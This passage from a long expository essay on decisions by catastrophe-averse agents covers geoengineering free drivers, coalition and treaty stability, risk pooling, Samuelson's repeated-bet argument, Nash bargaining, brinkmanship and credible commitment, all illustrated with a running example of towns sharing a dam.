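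Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls such an agent a free driver, because it provides too much, unlike a free rider, who provides too little. His main example is solar geoengineering, such as cooling the planet with sulphate aerosols. It would be so cheap that the country that wanted the most cooling could set the temperature for everyone.

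In Weitzman's model, each unit above an agent's preferred level costs it $\lambda$, and each unit below costs it $1 - \lambda$. He proves that total cost is lowest at the level agents would reach by voting if an increase needed the support of a share $\lambda$ of the voters and a decrease needed a share $1 - \lambda$. He proposes $\lambda = 3/4$ for geoengineering, though he admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Under this rule, eight towns in the valley would support lowering the water by a third foot, but only seven would support a fourth, so the water would fall by three feet. The total cost to the towns would be 9.25, compared with 33.75 if the tenth town got the level it preferred.

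The more the towns fear overdoing it, the closer the rule comes to a veto. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the town that wants the smallest change decides. If they mainly fear doing too little, the rule instead favours the free driver, and at $\lambda = 0.05$ the water should fall by the full ten feet. Weitzman notes that this reversal could occur in some scenarios. His result requires every agent to have the same $\lambda$, which is unlikely if some are much more averse to catastrophe than others.

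Experiments confirm that free driving happens. Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, had Italian students make decisions in pairs, with six pairs to a group. The group's ideal total production was 2 for two of the pairs, 6 for another two and 10 for the last two. Each unit cost 4 tokens to produce, and each pair lost 10 tokens for every unit between the group's total and the pair's ideal. Total earnings were highest at 6, but production averaged 9.8, and the groups earned 82% of the maximum.

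When pairs could cancel each other's production, the average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level, but earnings fell to 34% of the maximum. The pairs wasted effort working against each other, and lost even more because the total varied widely. It was zero or lower in about 23% of cases and 15 or higher in about 16%. This matters to catastrophe-averse agents because extreme totals can be ruinous even when the average is good. Being able to undo what a free driver does may therefore create a new danger while the old one remains.

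*Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar game with 192 American students in groups of three. The best level was again 6, but total production averaged 10.01. The player who wanted 10 produced only 6.4 on average, and the other two produced the rest, although theory predicted they would produce nothing. Someone watching only for a single extreme actor could therefore miss the problem. When only the largest individual effort counted, the player who wanted 10 produced 9.1, close to the predicted 10.

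Paying free drivers to stop is an alternative to a vote. In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023) let players offer others money if they produced a certain amount. In theory, these payments could have brought production down to the best level, but they helped only modestly. Even under a simplified scheme, payments took place only 48% of the time with two decision-makers and 28% of the time with six. Many offers would not have benefited both sides, and players rejected some that would have.

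None of these experiments involved a catastrophe. The effects of production were certain, and players lost modest sums when the result differed from their ideal. The experiments show that people with different aims will overprovide something cheap, but not how those people would behave if overproviding it might ruin everyone.

### When doing nothing is also dangerous

Fear made the towns more careful with the sluice because they could lose only a benefit worth 1 by leaving it shut. Suppose instead that the dam has a 3% chance of bursting if the water stays high. A town judging for itself should then open the sluice if it thinks the chance of causing a collapse is below 3%. This holds at $L = 100$ and at $L = 10{,}000$, because $L$ multiplies both risks equally. The town's error rate stays at about 5% however frightened it becomes, and ten such towns still destroy a weak dam about 40% of the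 time. They can still reduce that risk by allowing for one another's restraint or by voting, because those remedies improve their evidence and don't depend on fear.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a choice of this kind. In 1939 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and shared his idea with colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Being more averse to catastrophe could not have helped him decide whether to speak, because he had reason to fear both choices.

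Geoengineering presents a similar problem. Meier and Traeger (2026) observe that it could save lives and ecosystems, but that estimates of its benefits depend heavily on assumptions about the damage it would do, and that damage is very uncertain. A country will always refuse to cool the planet if it counts only the dangers of doing so, and may act too soon if it counts only the dangers of warming.

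An agent in this position should compare the total chance of catastrophe under each choice, including waiting to consult. Ten towns that each make the correction but never consult face a flood risk of about 0.8%. A vote requiring four towns to agree would cut this to about 0.4%. If the 3% risk is spread evenly over a hundred days, that reduction would justify a delay of about two weeks, but not two months. If the whole 3% fell within the next two days, waiting even one day for the vote would add more risk than the vote removed.

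## Acting with a partial coalition

Votes and shared evidence help towns that want the same thing. When each town would rather the others paid, some may still act together without waiting for the rest. Suppose the dam has a 10% chance of bursting, and each of ten towns can make one payment of $c = 1$ that cuts the whole valley's risk by one percentage point. A payment is then worth $b = L/100$ to each town. If $b$ is between 0.1 and 1, the towns are in a prisoner's dilemma.

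The economist Scott Barrett developed the standard model of such groups to study environmental treaties. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) divides the decision into three stages. First, each country decides whether to join. The members then jointly choose their effort to maximise their total payoff. Finally, each outsider chooses its effort for itself. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

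Outsiders contribute nothing, because $b$ is less than $c$. A contribution by one of $k$ members is worth $kb$ to the members together, so they contribute only if $kb$ is at least $c$. The stable coalition is the smallest group that meets this condition, so its size is $c/b$ rounded up to a whole number.

At $L = 30$, $b$ is 0.3 and $c/b$ is 3.33, so four towns act. Each member gains $4 \times 0.3 - 1 = 0.2$, and each outsider gains 1.2. The treaty makes each member pivotal, even though the dam has no threshold. If one left, a payment would be worth only 0.9 to the other three together, less than its cost of 1, so they would stop paying and the town that left would lose its 0.2. A fifth town would gain 0.5 as a member, but it already gets 1.2 by staying out.

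| Catastrophe loss $L$ | Towns that pay | Remaining chance of a burst | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 15 | 7 | 3% | 70% |
| 30 | 4 | 6% | 40% |
| 60 | 2 | 8% | 20% |
| 110 | 10, without a treaty | 0% | 100% |

### Why higher stakes can shrink the group

Between $L = 11$ and $L = 100$, a flood becomes more likely as the towns fear it more. A coalition can keep its members only if the others would stop paying when one left. At $L = 60$, if one town left a coalition of ten, each payment would still be worth 5.4 to the other nine combined, so they would keep paying. The town that left would save 1 and lose only 0.6. Further towns could leave for the same reason until only two remained.

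Above $L = 100$, the dilemma disappears because a coalition of one is enough, so every town pays by itself. Barrett's example is the ozone layer. Industrial countries gained so much from banning ozone-depleting chemicals that each would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The treaty's task was to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it.

Barrett also considers whether countries could do better if they met repeatedly. If everyone threatened to stop cooperating forever after a single defection, patient countries could sustain cooperation in a group of any size. But after a defection they would all gain by starting again, so the threat is not believable. A milder punishment is for the others to stop until the defector has made up for its lapse by contributing alone. During that time each of the others gets $b$, whereas restarting full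 cooperation would give it $Nb - c$. They will carry out the punishment only if $b$ is at least as large, which requires

$$N \leq 1 + \frac{c}{b}.$$

At $b = 0.3$ this allows at most four countries, the same number as in the three-stage model. It also does not help much if countries always keep their promises. The three-stage model already assumes that members do, and its coalition is still small because no country has to join.

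The model also leaves open which four towns should act and, as in the volunteer's dilemma, each would rather leave it to the others.

### Building a defence or restraining a harm

These towns know what a payment is worth. *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty* (Boucher and Bramoullé, 2010) adds uncertainty about that value, $b$, and a curved utility function. In this model, the effect on the coalition depends on whether its members are building something useful or refraining from something harmful.

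First, suppose the ten towns can develop an untested flood barrier. Each can contribute up to 30 units of effort at a cost of 1 per unit, and a unit is equally likely to be worth 0.15 or 0.45 to every town. If the towns knew a unit was worth 0.3, the average, four of them would contribute 30 units each. With uncertainty, each member of a group of four would either lose 0.4 or gain 0.8 for each unit that every member contributed. Contributing more increases the risk, so towns with CARA utility and $a = 1$ would contribute only about 0.6 units each.

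With seven members, a unit is worth at least 1.05 to the group, so each member contributes all 30 units. If one left, the other six would cut back to about 1.6 units each, which deters it from leaving. Uncertainty thus holds a larger coalition together by reducing what smaller ones contribute. But the coalition of four, which contributes almost nothing, is also stable, so the towns could get stuck there. Boucher and Bramoullé likewise find that a treaty with few members and little effort can be stable even when a better one is too.

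Now suppose the towns release storm water into the reservoir. Each town can release up to 30 units, and each unit saves that town 1 but does either 0.15 or 0.45 of damage to every town. Outsiders keep releasing water, so the members face an uncertain loss whatever they do. Holding back their own water reduces that uncertainty, and the members of a cautious coalition act almost as if they knew the damage would be high. Three members are then enough, because each unit held back spares them 1.35 of damage in the worse case, more than the 1 saved by releasing it. A fourth town can stay out knowing that the other three will act without it.

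In general, Boucher and Bramoullé find that when countries build a public good, uncertainty never raises the effort of a given number of treaty members and never lowers participation. When countries restrain a shared harm, uncertainty never lowers the effort of a given number of members and never raises participation. In one of their simulations of a shared harm, with 100 countries, greater uncertainty reduced the treaty from ten members to nine, and the remaining members' effort dropped at the same point.

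Hong and Karp (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements with endogenous or exogenous risk*, argue that the deciding factor is whether effort raises or lowers the variance of a country's income. By that test, mending the dam belongs with holding back storm water. The repair is something the towns build, but it reduces a danger they already face. Aversion to catastrophe will therefore often make members work harder and outsiders more comfortable staying out. The one exception Hong and Karp find is that greater risk aversion raises expected participation when countries decide at random whether to join.

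### Caution without a treaty

Caution can do more good when there is no coalition for others to exploit. In *Can Uncertainty Alleviate the Commons Problem?*, Bramoullé and Treich (2007) prove that when each country chooses its own emissions, risk-averse countries emit no more if the damage is uncertain than if it is certain. Damage becomes less predictable as pollution rises, so a country that cuts its emissions reduces the risk to itself and its neighbours.

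The benefit of lower releases can exceed the harm from uncertainty. Suppose ten towns release a total of $E$ units of water, and each suffers damage of $\theta E^2/2$. If $\theta$ is known to be 1, total releases are 1 and each town gets a payoff of −0.40. Now let $\theta$ be normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation one third, and give the towns CARA utility with $a = 9$. Total releases fall to about 0.77, and each town is as well off as it would be with a guaranteed payoff of −0.26. The towns dislike the uncertainty, but it leads them to cut releases that were far too high.

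The result compares uncertainty with certainty. Increasing an existing risk has a less predictable effect, because a country may also emit more to build up reliable income. Bramoullé and Treich show that emissions always fall if countries lack this motive, which economists call prudence.

### Signing before or after the facts are known

Towns that expect research to determine $b$ could wait for the result before forming a coalition. If they learn that $b$ is 0.15, seven towns will act, and if they learn that it is 0.45, three will. For every unit of effort per member, the valley gains 3.5 in the first case and 10.5 in the second, an average of 7. Risk-neutral towns should sign without waiting, because they would form a coalition of four, for an average gain of 8. Very cautious towns restraining a shared harm should wait, because if they signed first they would form a coalition of only three,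 for an average gain of 6.

These figures leave out the danger of delay. If the dam might burst during the research, even cautious towns may do better with a coalition of three now. Earlier studies of risk-neutral countries differed on whether to negotiate before or after the uncertainty is resolved. Boucher and Bramoullé cite a 2007 paper by Kolstad in which negotiating afterwards may be better, and 1998 work by Na and Shin that supports negotiating before. Boucher and Bramoullé's own results imply that research can damage a coalition that is building something, because it removes the uncertainty that held the coalition together, but can increase participation in one that is restraining a harm.

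Sometimes a group's own behaviour affects the risk it faces. *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty* (Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel, 2014) models two periods in which pollution in the first raises the chance that damage becomes much worse in the second. This link can increase participation, and a large enough potential increase in damage can overcome the usual problem of small coalitions. All countries may cooperate in the model, which is impossible if pollution does not affect the chance of the increase. This is encouraging for agents who fear a sudden change for the worse, provided they believe their own restraint makes it less likely.

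### Treaties that face a threshold

A known threshold changes the incentive to leave. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) applies the three-stage model to Milinski's collective-risk game, with a 90% risk and all payments made at once. If all six players join, each pays 20 under the treaty. If one leaves, the other five pay only 84 between them, or 16.80 each. The outsider must then either pay the missing 36, which is the most it is willing to pay, or let the group fail. It ends up with 4 instead of the 20 it would have kept by staying, so nobody leaves.

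An outsider with a catastrophe penalty of $K = 160$ would contribute all 40 of its units, so the members could leave it an even larger share of the total. A country that strongly fears catastrophe therefore has a strong reason to join this treaty. But the argument assumes that the members commit themselves first. If an outsider could first commit to contributing nothing, the other five would have to contribute 24 each, and at a 90% risk they would be willing to. Barrett defends his assumption on the grounds that treaties bind their members under international law, while countries remain free not to join.

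He then considers countries that face gradual climate change as well as a possible catastrophe. In an example with twenty countries, he calculates how large the loss from catastrophe must be, for each country, before it is worth cutting emissions enough to rule it out. The middle column shows this for the countries acting as one, and the last column shows when a treaty can hold them to it:

| Cut in emissions needed | Worthwhile for all together | A treaty can sustain it |
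|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 8,703 |
| 450 to 750 | 153 | 13,323 |

Even a narrow range of uncertainty about the threshold makes the loss required for a treaty about twenty times larger, for the same reason that cooperation collapsed in the experiments on uncertain thresholds. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine set to cause a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases would solve the problem.

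A catastrophe-averse country may well put its loss above 8,703, but it still needs others to do the same, since the calculation assumes all twenty countries have equal losses.

### Whether to join, stay out or form a smaller group

If an agent's own effort is worth more to it than the effort costs ($b > c$), it should act whatever the others do, but it may do better to stay outside the coalition. Suppose one frightened town has $L = 110$ and the other nine have $L = 30$. Four of the nine can form a stable coalition while the frightened town pays separately, so five towns pay. Each of the four stays in because the rest would stop if it left. If the frightened town joined them, that threat would disappear, because the others know it will act anyway. The four could then leave, and in the end only the frightened town would pay.

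If $b$ is below $c$, the agent should join only if the coalition might otherwise fail. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the other $k-1$ members give up if it stays out. Joining is better when

$$\pi > \frac{c-b}{(k-1)\,b}.$$

With three other members, a town with $L = 30$ should join if it sees more than a 78% chance that they will give up without it. The threshold falls to 22% at $L = 60$ and 4% at $L = 90$. As in the earlier games without a wall, greater fear favours joining.

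Joining may still be worse than buying a wall, because a partial coalition leaves some of the risk in place. At $L = 60$, each member of a coalition of two pays 1 and faces an 8% chance of a flood, for a total expected cost of 5.8. If a perfect wall costs 5, both should build one instead. In a coalition of four, the expected cost per member is 4.6, which is less than the cost of a wall. This coalition is also stable, because if one town left, the expected cost for the other three would rise to 5.2 and they would build walls. The option of building walls makes their threat to abandon the repair believable, and so raises the size of the stable coalition from two to four. At $L = 1{,}000$, even one missing payment leaves each town with an expected loss of 10, so a town should prefer the repair to a wall only if it is confident that all ten will pay.

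Several small groups can sometimes achieve what one large group cannot. If no walls are for sale and $L = 60$, a treaty among all ten towns shrinks to two members, but five separate pairs could include every town. Each town would gain 5. If a town left its pair, its partner would stop paying too, and the town would gain only 4.8 from the other eight payments. This works here because the tenth payment is as useful as the first. If the early payments brought most of the benefit, the last pair would have little reason to form.

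Splitting a large group is therefore not a general solution. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports a model in which splitting United Nations climate talks into smaller blocs does not help, but negotiating among only the twenty or so largest emitters does, even if those talks end in two or three competing treaties.

A coalition can also ask less of its members. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that coalitions whose members cooperate only partially can be large and can grow over time. One way to represent partial cooperation is to have each town count only a tenth of the benefit its payment brings to each other member. At $L = 60$, a town would then pay only if the coalition had at least eight members, and a coalition of eight would be stable. That coalition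 would cut the chance of a burst to 2%, compared with 8% for the coalition of two that maximises its members' total payoff. But its stability depends on the other seven really being willing to stop paying if one member leaves, even though they would be better off continuing.

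## Pooling risk and dividing the gains

So far the towns have mostly faced a single flood. Other catastrophes are private, such as a fire that burns only one town's grain store. A group can't always prevent such losses, but it can spread each one across enough towns that none is ruined.

Suppose each of ten towns holds 100 units and has a 1% chance of losing them all in a fire. Ruin means ending below 50. A town on its own has a 1% chance of ruin. If the towns pool whatever survives and divide it equally, each fire costs every town 10 units, so ruin takes at least six fires. If the fires are independent, the chance of that is about

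$$\binom{10}{6} \times 0.01^6 \times 0.99^4 \approx 0.0000000002,$$

or 2 in 10 billion. Average wealth is 99 either way, so a risk-neutral town gains nothing from the pool. For a town with CARA utility and $a = 0.05$, standing alone is as good as having 81.9 for certain, and joining the pool is as good as having 98.7.

If a single event would burn all ten stores, pooling leaves the chance of ruin at 1%. If each town instead faces a 0.1% risk from a common event and a 0.9% risk of its own, pooling removes almost all of the separate risk but none of the common one. Adding more towns with the same common risk would barely help, so a town should look for partners whose disasters are unlikely to coincide with its own.

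Pooling can also hurt towns with little to spare. If each town needs 95 units to survive, one fire anywhere ruins all ten members, and each town's chance of ruin rises from 1% to 9.6%.

### Careless members and departing ones

Insurance can make each member less careful. Suppose a town has a 2% risk of fire, which it can halve by paying 0.3 units for a night watchman. On its own, the town cuts its average loss by 1 unit if it hires him. In the pool it saves only 0.1, because the other nine towns bear nine-tenths of any loss, so a town that considers only its average wealth dismisses him. If every town does this, each one's average cost rises from 1.3 to 2. Even so, each member of a pool without watchmen has only about a 1 in 80 million chance of ruin, far below the 1% risk that a town with a watchman faces on its own.

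The pool can restore the incentive by making each town bear the first 25 units of its own loss. The watchman then saves a town 0.325 units on average, which is more than he costs. A town that has the only fire still keeps about 67 units.

People may also take more care when deciding for a group than for themselves. Gong, Baron and Kunreuther (2013), in *Why do groups cooperate more than individuals to reduce risks?*, compared groups with individuals in prisoner's dilemmas. Groups cooperated less than individuals when outcomes were certain but more when cooperation reduced a risk, partly because members wanted to avoid guilt and blame if things went wrong.

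A different problem arises when members face unequal risks. Suppose a town with a 1% risk joins nine that each have a 3% risk. Its average loss rises from 1 to 2.8, so a risk-neutral town would leave. At $a = 0.05$ the town should stay, because membership is still worth as much to it as a certain 96.4. Aversion to catastrophe can therefore keep the safest members in a pool even though they subsidise the others.

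*Sharing Risk Under Heterogeneity* (2022) models voluntary pools like the Dutch Broodfonds, in which groups of up to 50 self-employed workers support members who fall ill. In February 2022, 622 of these groups had 28,215 members in total. Members can leave and take back their unspent contributions. In the model, people know their own risk but have to estimate everyone else's from the claims they see, so a chance run of high claims can lead some to leave and others to follow. Pools with more varied risks were less likely to succeed in general, but they coped better with temporary rises in claims than pools of people with similar risks, which more often collapsed completely.

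### Gambles that a member would refuse alone

A group that can absorb losses might also accept gambles that its members would refuse on their own. Samuelson examined a tempting argument for doing so in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. His chance of losing money overall would then have been less than 1 in 2,000.

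Samuelson replied that anyone who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth they might reach should also refuse the hundred. After 99 tosses, such a person would want to skip the last one, whatever the earlier results. A hundred bets are therefore worse than 99, which are worse than 98, and so on down to none. The colleague had considered the probability of a loss but ignored its possible size, which had grown to 10,000 dollars.

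A CARA agent meets Samuelson's condition automatically, because its wealth does not affect its choices. For $n$ independent bets with the same possible results $X$,

$$E\left[e^{-a(X_1 + \dots + X_n)}\right] = \left(E\left[e^{-aX}\right]\right)^n.$$

The agent should accept if this quantity is below 1. If the quantity is above 1 for one bet, it is even higher for a hundred bets.

Samuelson thought that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of a hundredth of the size. Insurers reduce risk in this way, by dividing it among many owners. The table shows what Samuelson's bet is worth to each town taking part, if it has CARA utility with $a = 0.01$:

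| | Equivalent to a certain gain or loss of |
|---|---|
| One town takes one bet | −36 |
| One town takes ten bets | −355 |
| Ten towns share one bet | +3.9 |
| Ten towns share ten bets | +39 |

The ten towns should jointly accept a bet that each would refuse alone, but only because they can split the loss. They can't split the loss from wrongly opening the sluice, because every town loses $L$ in a collapse, however many of them agreed to take the risk.

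Other utility functions can give different answers. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the certain cure, even if it must make the same choice 2,540 times, but with more repetitions it prefers to gamble every time. The worst outcome in this example, however, is curing nobody. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan 2024) studies people who become less risk-averse as they grow richer and who might lose nearly everything. In one example, a person needs at least 401 in wealth to accept Samuelson's bet once and 1,103 to accept it eleven times, just above the 1,100 that eleven losses would cost. Repetition is therefore a poor reason for a catastrophe-averse agent to accept gambles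 that could ruin it.

### Many copies making the same choice

A version of the long-run argument might apply to an agent even if it makes a choice only once. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, starts from evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good the world is likely to be given that the agent chooses it. If the world contains many similar agents facing similar choices, one agent's decision is evidence about the others' decisions.

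Suppose an agent can save one life for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. If a million others are likely to choose as it does, it is in effect choosing between saving a million lives for certain and taking a million separate gambles, which would almost certainly save more lives in total. Many kinds of risk-averse agent would then take the gamble. The argument applies to moral choices, in which distant lives count as much as nearby ones, but not to the choices of a town that cares only about its own survival.

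Forethought considers whether AI systems might use this reasoning to abandon risk aversion, and answers that CARA agents would not. This is correct for any finite number of copies making independent gambles, by the same equation as before. But Wilkinson argues that the universe may well contain infinitely many such agents. On his way of comparing infinite worlds, the option with the higher average is then certain to produce the better world, so even a CARA agent should prefer it. An agent with bounded utility could reject this argument if it thought the number of agents might be finite, but Wilkinson thinks this would require an extreme attitude.

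The gambles also have to be largely independent. Wilkinson allows some connection between their results, provided it fades with distance. Copies of an AI system that all relied on the same mistaken belief would fail together, so pooling their gambles would offer no protection against that failure.

### Who gets the gains

Pooling and insurance create gains that the parties must divide. A town with $a = 0.05$ would pay up to 18.1 units for full cover against its 1% risk of fire. Providing that cover would cost a risk-neutral insurer 1 unit on average, so any price between 1 and 18.1 benefits both the town and the insurer.

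The standard model of such negotiations is John Nash's bargaining solution. Baqaee (2011), in *Sharing a Risky Cake*, gives its formula for two players dividing a fixed amount $x$. If player 1 receives $w$, they choose $w$ to maximise

$$\left(u_1(w) - d_1\right)\left(u_2(x-w) - d_2\right),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their utilities if the talks fail. Nash showed that only this solution meets four conditions. It treats identical players alike, wastes nothing, does not depend on the units of utility, and does not change when options that the players would not have chosen disappear.

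Suppose two agents can share 100 units and get nothing if they disagree. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their utilities, two risk-neutral agents take 50 each. If the second agent's utility is instead the square root of its share, the solution maximises $w\sqrt{100-w}$, where $w$ is the first agent's share, so the first agent gets about 67 and the second about 33. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, in general, an agent that becomes more risk-averse helps its opponent when the agreement itself carries no risk.

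Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz gave a measure of this weakness, which they called fear of ruin. If breakdown has a utility of zero, an agent's fear of ruin at a share $x$ is $u(x)/u'(x)$, its utility divided by the utility of one more unit. An agent with a fear of ruin of 50 would accept up to about a 1 in 50 chance of breakdown to gain one more unit. At an equal split, the risk-neutral agent's fear of ruin is 50 and the other's is 100, so the risk-neutral agent can bargain harder. Nash's solution divides the gains so that both agents have a fear of ruin of about 67.

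*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that an agent bargains less effectively when it is more averse to gambles that might end in breakdown or something about as bad. An agent can be more averse than another to every gamble among reasonably good outcomes and still be the tougher bargainer. Catastrophe-averse agents are therefore weaker bargainers if failing to agree would lead to the catastrophe.

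A town can also be in a weak bargaining position without being risk-averse. Suppose two risk-neutral towns can gain 100 units from a joint canal, but if the talks fail, one of them will flood and lose $L$. Nash's solution gives that town $(100 - L)/2$. At $L = 60$ it gets 20 and its neighbour gets 80, and at $L = 200$ it gives up the whole gain and pays another 50. If the town could instead prevent the flood by building a wall for 5, failure would cost it only 5, and its share would rise to 47.5. It would get this larger share without building the wall, because the towns would reach a deal.

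How much a risk-averse player gets also depends on how the parties bargain. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and greater toughness raises the risk of breakdown. The more risk-averse player gets less. But Kohlscheen and O'Connell's *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* (2008) finds that risk aversion may help a player when the two take turns making offers and both lose from delay.

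### When the agreement is the danger

Risk aversion usually worsens an agent's bargaining terms, but it can improve them if the agreement itself might ruin the agent. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found this exception for agreements that might leave a player worse off than no agreement. The more risk-averse the player, the more the other side has to offer to make the risk worthwhile.

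Suppose a risk-neutral town would gain 100 units if its neighbour hosted a reservoir, but there is a 10% chance that the reservoir would cost the host 100. The table compares the payment that a host with CARA utility would receive under Nash's solution with its share of a riskless 100:

| Host's risk aversion | Share of a riskless 100 | Payment for hosting the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50 | 55 |
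| $a = 0.01$ | 44 | 54 |
| $a = 0.05$ | 30 | 72 |
| $a = 0.2$ | 14 | 93 |

A mildly risk-averse host gets slightly less than a risk-neutral one, because it fears losing the deal more than it fears the reservoir. At higher levels of aversion, it fears the reservoir more. It can then insist on a high price because it would be better off refusing a low one.

The experiments in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* partly support this. They found that a player who bears the risk, by keeping whatever is left after paying the other, can benefit from it when bargaining. Contrary to the theory, the less risk-averse players took better advantage of this. A very risk-averse agent may have a strong case for better terms but be too timid to press it.

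### Threats and brinkmanship

If others know that an agent will give up a lot to avoid a catastrophe, they have a reason to threaten one. A plain threat to flood both towns is hard to believe, because carrying it out after a refusal would gain the threatener nothing. Schelling described a way around this problem called brinkmanship, in which the threatener deliberately creates a shared risk that neither side fully controls.

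Suppose an upstream town demands 5 units from its neighbour. Until one side gives way, the upstream town leaves a gate set so that each day there is a probability $q$ that both towns flood. Even if the neighbour were certain that the upstream town would give way tomorrow, it should hold out for another day only if its expected loss from a flood, $qL$, is less than 5. With $L = 1{,}000$, the neighbour should tolerate a daily risk of up to 0.5%, but an upstream town that fears floods less, with $L = 100$, could tolerate up to 5%. If the upstream town sets the risk at 1%, it can expect its neighbour to give in first. It would have no such advantage if both towns had $L = 1{,}000$.

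CARA agents are much easier to influence with threats than with bribes. With $a = 0.01$ per dollar, a 1% chance of winning any sum is worth at most about 1 dollar, but an agent with enough to lose would pay about 540 dollars to remove a 1% chance of losing 1,000 dollars. An AI system trained to have this attitude might therefore ignore an outsider's extravagant promises but give in to a threat against what it had already earned.

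The cost of acting alone limits this exposure, since a town that can buy a perfect wall for 5 should never pay more than 5 to avoid a flood. The town could also hide how much it fears a flood, but partners who need to know that it will contribute would then have less reason to trust it.

Extreme fear is not always a reason to give in, either. Suppose refusing carries a 1% chance of a flood, but paying would encourage other towns to make similar threats, which would add two percentage points to the later risk. The town should then refuse, however large $L$ is, because paying makes a flood more likely. If it can commit in advance to refusing, it may not receive the threat.

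Pooling also helps by reducing how much a town should give up to remove a threat. A town with $a = 0.05$ would give up as much as 18.1 units to remove a 1% threat to its grain store. If it shares any loss equally with nine similar towns, each of the ten should give up at most 0.13 units, or 1.3 in total.

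## Making commitments that others can believe

Drawing lots, joining a coalition and refusing a threat all depend on whether others believe what a town says it will do. Others will readily believe a promise that the town will want to keep when the time comes. For any other promise, the town needs a precommitment, a step taken in advance that prevents or penalises breaking it.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim sincerely wants to promise silence, but will have no reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The victim benefits from giving the kidnapper a secret he could reveal, because the kidnapper then has a reason to believe the promise.

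### Lost options, deposits and fines

A town can make a similar move by giving up the option of building its own wall. With $L = 100$, each of the two towns needs 96% trust in the other before it should pay for the joint repair. If one town visibly sells the land for its wall, it should pay even if it sees only a 1% chance that its neighbour will. The neighbour still needs 96% trust, but now has good reason for it. The sum of the two thresholds falls from 1.92, which made building walls risk-dominant, to 0.97, which makes the repair risk-dominant. This works however large $L$ is, because a wall costs more than twice as much as a contribution. But if the neighbour builds a wall anyway, the town that sold its land will flood, though a wall costing 5 would have protected it.

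A deposit keeps the wall available but makes it more expensive to choose. If each town leaves a deposit $D$ with an outsider, and forfeits it by not paying for the repair, the trust needed falls to

$$p \geq 1 - \frac{d - c + D}{L}.$$

| Deposit | Trust needed at $L = 100$ | Trust needed at $L = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.976 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.946 |
| 96 | 0 | 0.90 |

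A deposit slightly above 1 would stop a greedy town from keeping its contribution when the others had already paid enough. It would take a much larger deposit to hold a frightened town to its promise, because the town would forfeit 20 to avoid a serious risk of losing 1,000. The deposit costs nothing if both towns pay, but each must be able to raise the money, and the outsider holding it must be somewhere the flood can't reach.

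A town may also hesitate to leave a deposit before its neighbour does. *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) analyses a scheme that avoids this problem by making deposits take effect only if everyone makes one. At $L = 100$, a town could then offer 96 without having to trust its neighbour. If the neighbour refuses, the town gets its money back, and if the neighbour accepts, both towns will want to pay for the repair.

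A court or treaty body that fines defaulters can replace the deposit, but experiments by Jiang and colleagues suggest that defaulters must be nearly certain to be fined.

### When there may be no next time

When no court can enforce a commitment, agents usually rely on reputation instead. In the two-town prisoner's dilemma with $L = 75$, each town gains 0.5 a year if both pay, and a town can gain an extra 0.25 once by not paying. If its neighbour would then stop paying for good, the town should keep paying as long as it values each year's gains at least a third as much as the previous year's.

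This works less well if a broken promise might destroy the people who would have punished it. Let $h$ be the chance that a breach causes the catastrophe, $F$ the penalty that any survivors would impose, and $g$ what the town saves by breaking its word. The town should keep its promise when

$$hL + (1-h)F \geq g.$$

With $g = 1$ and $F = 5$, a town that would flood along with its neighbours has ample reason to keep its promise, since its expected loss from flooding grows as the expected penalty shrinks. But a town with a perfect wall loses nothing in the flood, so it faces only the expected penalty, which is 4.5 if its breach has a 10% chance of destroying the valley and 0.5 if the chance is 90%. Reputation therefore gives the least protection against well-protected partners and against the breaches most likely to destroy the valley.

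Repetition also normally lets partners learn from small disappointments, but a neighbour that has kept twenty promises about road repairs has shown little about what it will do when the dam cracks. Schelling's remedy is to divide a large promise into small steps, so that each side can test the other's good faith at little risk. If the two towns pay in ten instalments of 0.1, and a neighbour that pays the first can be relied on for the rest, a town risks 0.1 for a chance to save 4, so it needs only about 2% trust to begin. However, it must still have time to build its wall if the neighbour stops paying, and a neighbour that skips only the last instalment can still ruin the repair.

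### Promising first

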